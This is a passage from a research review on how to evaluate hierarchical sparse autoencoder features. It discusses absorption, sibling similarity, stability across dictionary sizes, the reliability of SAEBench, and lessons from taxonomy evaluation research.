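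Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty because the penalty counts parent and child separately. If it ignored a parent whose child is active, coding without absorption would incur a penalty of 0.3 for the inputs with only the parent and 0.2 for those with both. The total of 0.5 is the same as with absorption, so the incentive would disappear. The conflict is therefore mostly a product of training. But changing the penalty this way would require knowing the parent-child links during training, and the SAE could lower its penalty by making a useful but unrelated feature the parent.

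Under any penalty, a hierarchy would still limit how much an SAE can describe at once. For example, an SAE with 64 active features and a four-level hierarchy can describe at most 16 concepts in full detail if they share no ancestors. But this limit doesn't make implication and sparsity incompatible.

Siblings should be similar, but they shouldn't be duplicates. Whether this is a conflict depends on how researchers measure it. With the child directions $v + \alpha r_i$ from the HiPACE calculation, the cosine similarity of two siblings is

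$$\frac{1}{1 + \alpha^2}.$$

The similarity between sibling directions is 0.67 when $\alpha^2$ is 0.5 and approaches 1 as the children become identical. If researchers use this number to measure both similarity and distinctness, raising one necessarily lowers the other, so a standard would have to set a target range instead of rewarding the highest score. But if they measure distinctness by how often siblings are active together, the two requirements don't conflict, because features for two dog breeds can have similar directions and never be active on the same token.

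A hierarchy's faithfulness to the model can conflict with its match to human categories, and no SAE can fix this. If CLIP represents billiards and swimming pools together, a faithful hierarchy has to include that link even though people would not group the two. The conflict disappears if we only require that people can understand each concept, because "things called pool" is a strange category but an easy one to understand.

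Peng and colleagues offer the best evidence that SAEs can add finer detail and stay stable, two goals that seem to conflict because features split as the dictionary grows. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE. Pairs of SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their features.

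Their theory also predicts that a parent lost to splitting should return in a sufficiently large SAE if the sparsity is set appropriately. In all three of their hierarchies, the SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 features were best at recovering every level. In some cases, the parent became harder to find as the dictionary grew and then came back, so someone who had stopped at a medium size would have concluded that learning more detailed features destroys general ones.

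This makes a logical conflict unlikely, but it doesn't show that training avoids the problem. The 70% figure is for features already in the small SAE, and the finer features that appear only in larger ones may be less stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features in Pythia-160M rose sharply with dictionary size.

### Different purposes

Grandien and colleagues point out that their measures matter to different degrees for different uses. Someone exploring a model's concepts needs clear features in sensible places and can tolerate inconsistent activation. Someone steering a model with a link already known to make sense needs consistent activation most. Auditing and saving computation, two of the other uses for a hierarchy, have different needs again:

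| Purpose | What has to hold | What matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring concepts | Clear concepts, general parents and related siblings | Consistent joint activation |
| Steering | The parent is active whenever the child is, and changing it affects the output | Whether every feature has a place in the graph |
| Auditing | Later layers use the features as the link predicts | Agreement with human categories |
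| Saving computation | The SAE never needs a child when its parent is inactive | Whether anyone can name the parent |

None of the seven requirements covers the effect on the output, so they are incomplete for both steering and auditing.

These differences are a good reason not to combine everything into one score, because the right ranking of SAEs can depend on what they are used for. Suppose one SAE scores 0.9 for meaning and 0.6 for joint activation, and another scores 0.7 and 0.9. If meaning counts three times as much as joint activation, as it might for exploring, the first SAE has the higher weighted average, 0.83 to 0.75. If joint activation counts three times as much as meaning, as it might for steering, the second has the higher average, 0.85 to 0.68.

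Researchers with different purposes could still define and report the same measures and weight them differently. They would also often need to check the measures in the same order, with concepts first, then links, then joint activation.

Taxonomy researchers have a procedure for matching measures to purposes. *LLMTaxo* (2025), which concerns taxonomies of factual claims on social media, starts with a goal, turns it into a question and then chooses criteria that answer it. For example, the goal that topic labels should avoid confusion leads to the question of whether the labels are clear, precise and unambiguous, and human raters then score them on those criteria. An SAE paper that did the same would at least show whether its measures fit the intended use.

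### What the shared benchmarks cover

Researchers have a common benchmark suite for language-model SAEs, *SAEBench* (2025). It covers reconstruction, automated interpretability, absorption, unlearning and the detection of known properties with a few features, among other things. Chanin (2026) calls it the de facto standard in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Neither paper lists a score for whether one feature is the parent of another. The absorption test comes closest, but it uses a letter probe as the parent and doesn't evaluate a hierarchy graph.

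Another test in the suite, targeted probe perturbation, trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions, and then removes the SAE features that matter most to one class. If the SAE is good, this should lower the accuracy of that class's probe without affecting the others. The test resembles suppressing a child feature and checking its siblings, but it includes no parent feature, and it measures the effect on probes instead of on the model's output.

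Chanin checked six of the suite's measures and found that this test was one of the two least reliable. When 50 or more features were removed, its scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. On *SynthSAEBench* data, where the true concepts are known, its score at the usual setting barely correlated with how well an SAE had recovered them.

The other unreliable test measures how well researchers can remove spurious correlations by suppressing features. An artificial SAE with perfect features scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on this test, so the forest HSAE's poor results on it may be only weak evidence that its features are poor.

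Even the better measures often could not distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures differed between variants by clearly more than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, the best-scoring variant changed with each seed. The measures' rankings correlated moderately when the SAEs differed more (0.44 on average), but hardly at all for the similar variants (0.08).

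The lack of a link score is probably more a result of the disagreement than a cause of it, since nobody can add one to a benchmark without choosing a definition. But it also prolongs the disagreement, because researchers with a new hierarchical design can compare it with others on absorption and reconstruction but have to invent their own test for the hierarchy.

The requirements that Grandien and colleagues published in June 2026 could fill this gap, but there is little sign of that so far. Three papers from the following months use other measures:

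- Zhang and colleagues compare parent and child directions within WordNet families. Their review of earlier work discusses *SAEBench* but not the seven requirements.
- Shen and colleagues test all of a child's parents together. For one child, each parent covered most of its activations but was also active in many other places. The parents' joint activation still covered more than 90% of the child's and was much more specific to it.
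- Peng and colleagues check whether an SAE has features for both the parent and the child in labelled hierarchies.

Four months is a short time for a standard to spread. Shen and colleagues' work also suggests another requirement, because checking one parent and one child at a time can't show that several parents together pick out the child.

### Lessons from taxonomy research

Like SAE researchers, people who build taxonomies automatically usually have no correct answer to compare with when the subject is new, and they haven't agreed on a single test either. *RaTE* (2023) notes the lack of systematic evaluation methods and lists four general approaches: comparing the taxonomy with a reference, trying it in an application, checking how well it fits a collection of data, and asking experts to apply set criteria. Researchers have tried versions of all four on SAEs.

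Taxonomy research has a shorter list of qualities to aim for and a good way to test the scores themselves. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies*, start from seven qualities that earlier researchers had collected, including comprehensiveness, conciseness and mutual exclusiveness. They focus on robustness because it doesn't depend on how people use the taxonomy. In a robust taxonomy, concepts are distinct and siblings are closely related. They add logical adequacy, which requires each child to be a kind of its parent. Earlier lists left this out, presumably because people who build taxonomies by hand rarely violate it.

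Their score for robustness checks whether concepts with similar meanings are also close together in the taxonomy. For two concepts $a$ and $b$, closeness is

$$W_{ab} = \frac{2 \times \text{depth of their nearest shared ancestor}}{\text{depth of } a + \text{depth of } b},$$

where the top concept has depth 1. If "animal" is above "dog" and "bird", "poodle" and "beagle" under "dog" have a closeness of 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67. "Poodle" and "hen" share only "animal", so theirs is 0.33. The score is the rank correlation between this closeness and the similarity of the concepts' descriptions, over all pairs. For logical adequacy, a language model judges whether a statement such as "antipasto is a type of appetizer" follows from the description of antipasto.

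To test these scores, Wullschleger and colleagues damaged five good taxonomies by moving between 2% and 32% of the concepts, along with everything below them, to random places. Both scores fell as the damage increased. An older score, which looks only at groups of siblings at the bottom, didn't change when they moved only concepts higher up.

SAE researchers could do the same with ImageNet's classes or a synthetic hierarchy, which would quickly reveal any score that can't detect a bad hierarchy. The abstractness score might well fail, since a random grouping of ImageNet classes could score as well as the real one. The test should include small errors as well as random ones, because a mistake like putting eggs under chickens is harder to detect. When Wullschleger and colleagues moved concepts only to nearby parents, their robustness score tracked the damage less closely, while logical adequacy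 still tracked it well.

They also warn against comparing scores between taxonomies with different concepts. Two SAEs nearly always have different features, so the warning applies to most comparisons between SAE designs. It is safer to use scores to compare two ways of linking the features of the same SAE. To compare two SAEs, researchers would need a set of concepts that both represent or, as with sibling similarity, a chance baseline for each SAE.

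### One standard, several or none

Leask and colleagues give a reason to doubt that researchers should look for a single standard. They found that SAE features are neither complete nor indivisible, and they call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise fitting it to the task. A hierarchy links features to one another, so there can't be a single correct hierarchy if there is no single correct set of features.

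Peng and colleagues disagree about the features because their theory implies that larger SAEs recover more and more of a single set of basic concepts. The features that persist across dictionary sizes support this view, but so far only for two embedding models. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether such basic units exist and suggest looking for them by other methods.

Even if Leask and colleagues are right, their advice is about which dictionary to use, and researchers still need a way to tell which one suits the task. Two researchers could choose SAEs of different sizes, one for browsing and one for steering, and still use the same measure of how often a parent is active with its child. The view of Leask and colleagues does weaken the proposed requirement that the same hierarchy should appear at every dictionary size, but it is no reason to accept a link from "Republican" to expressions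 of time at any size.
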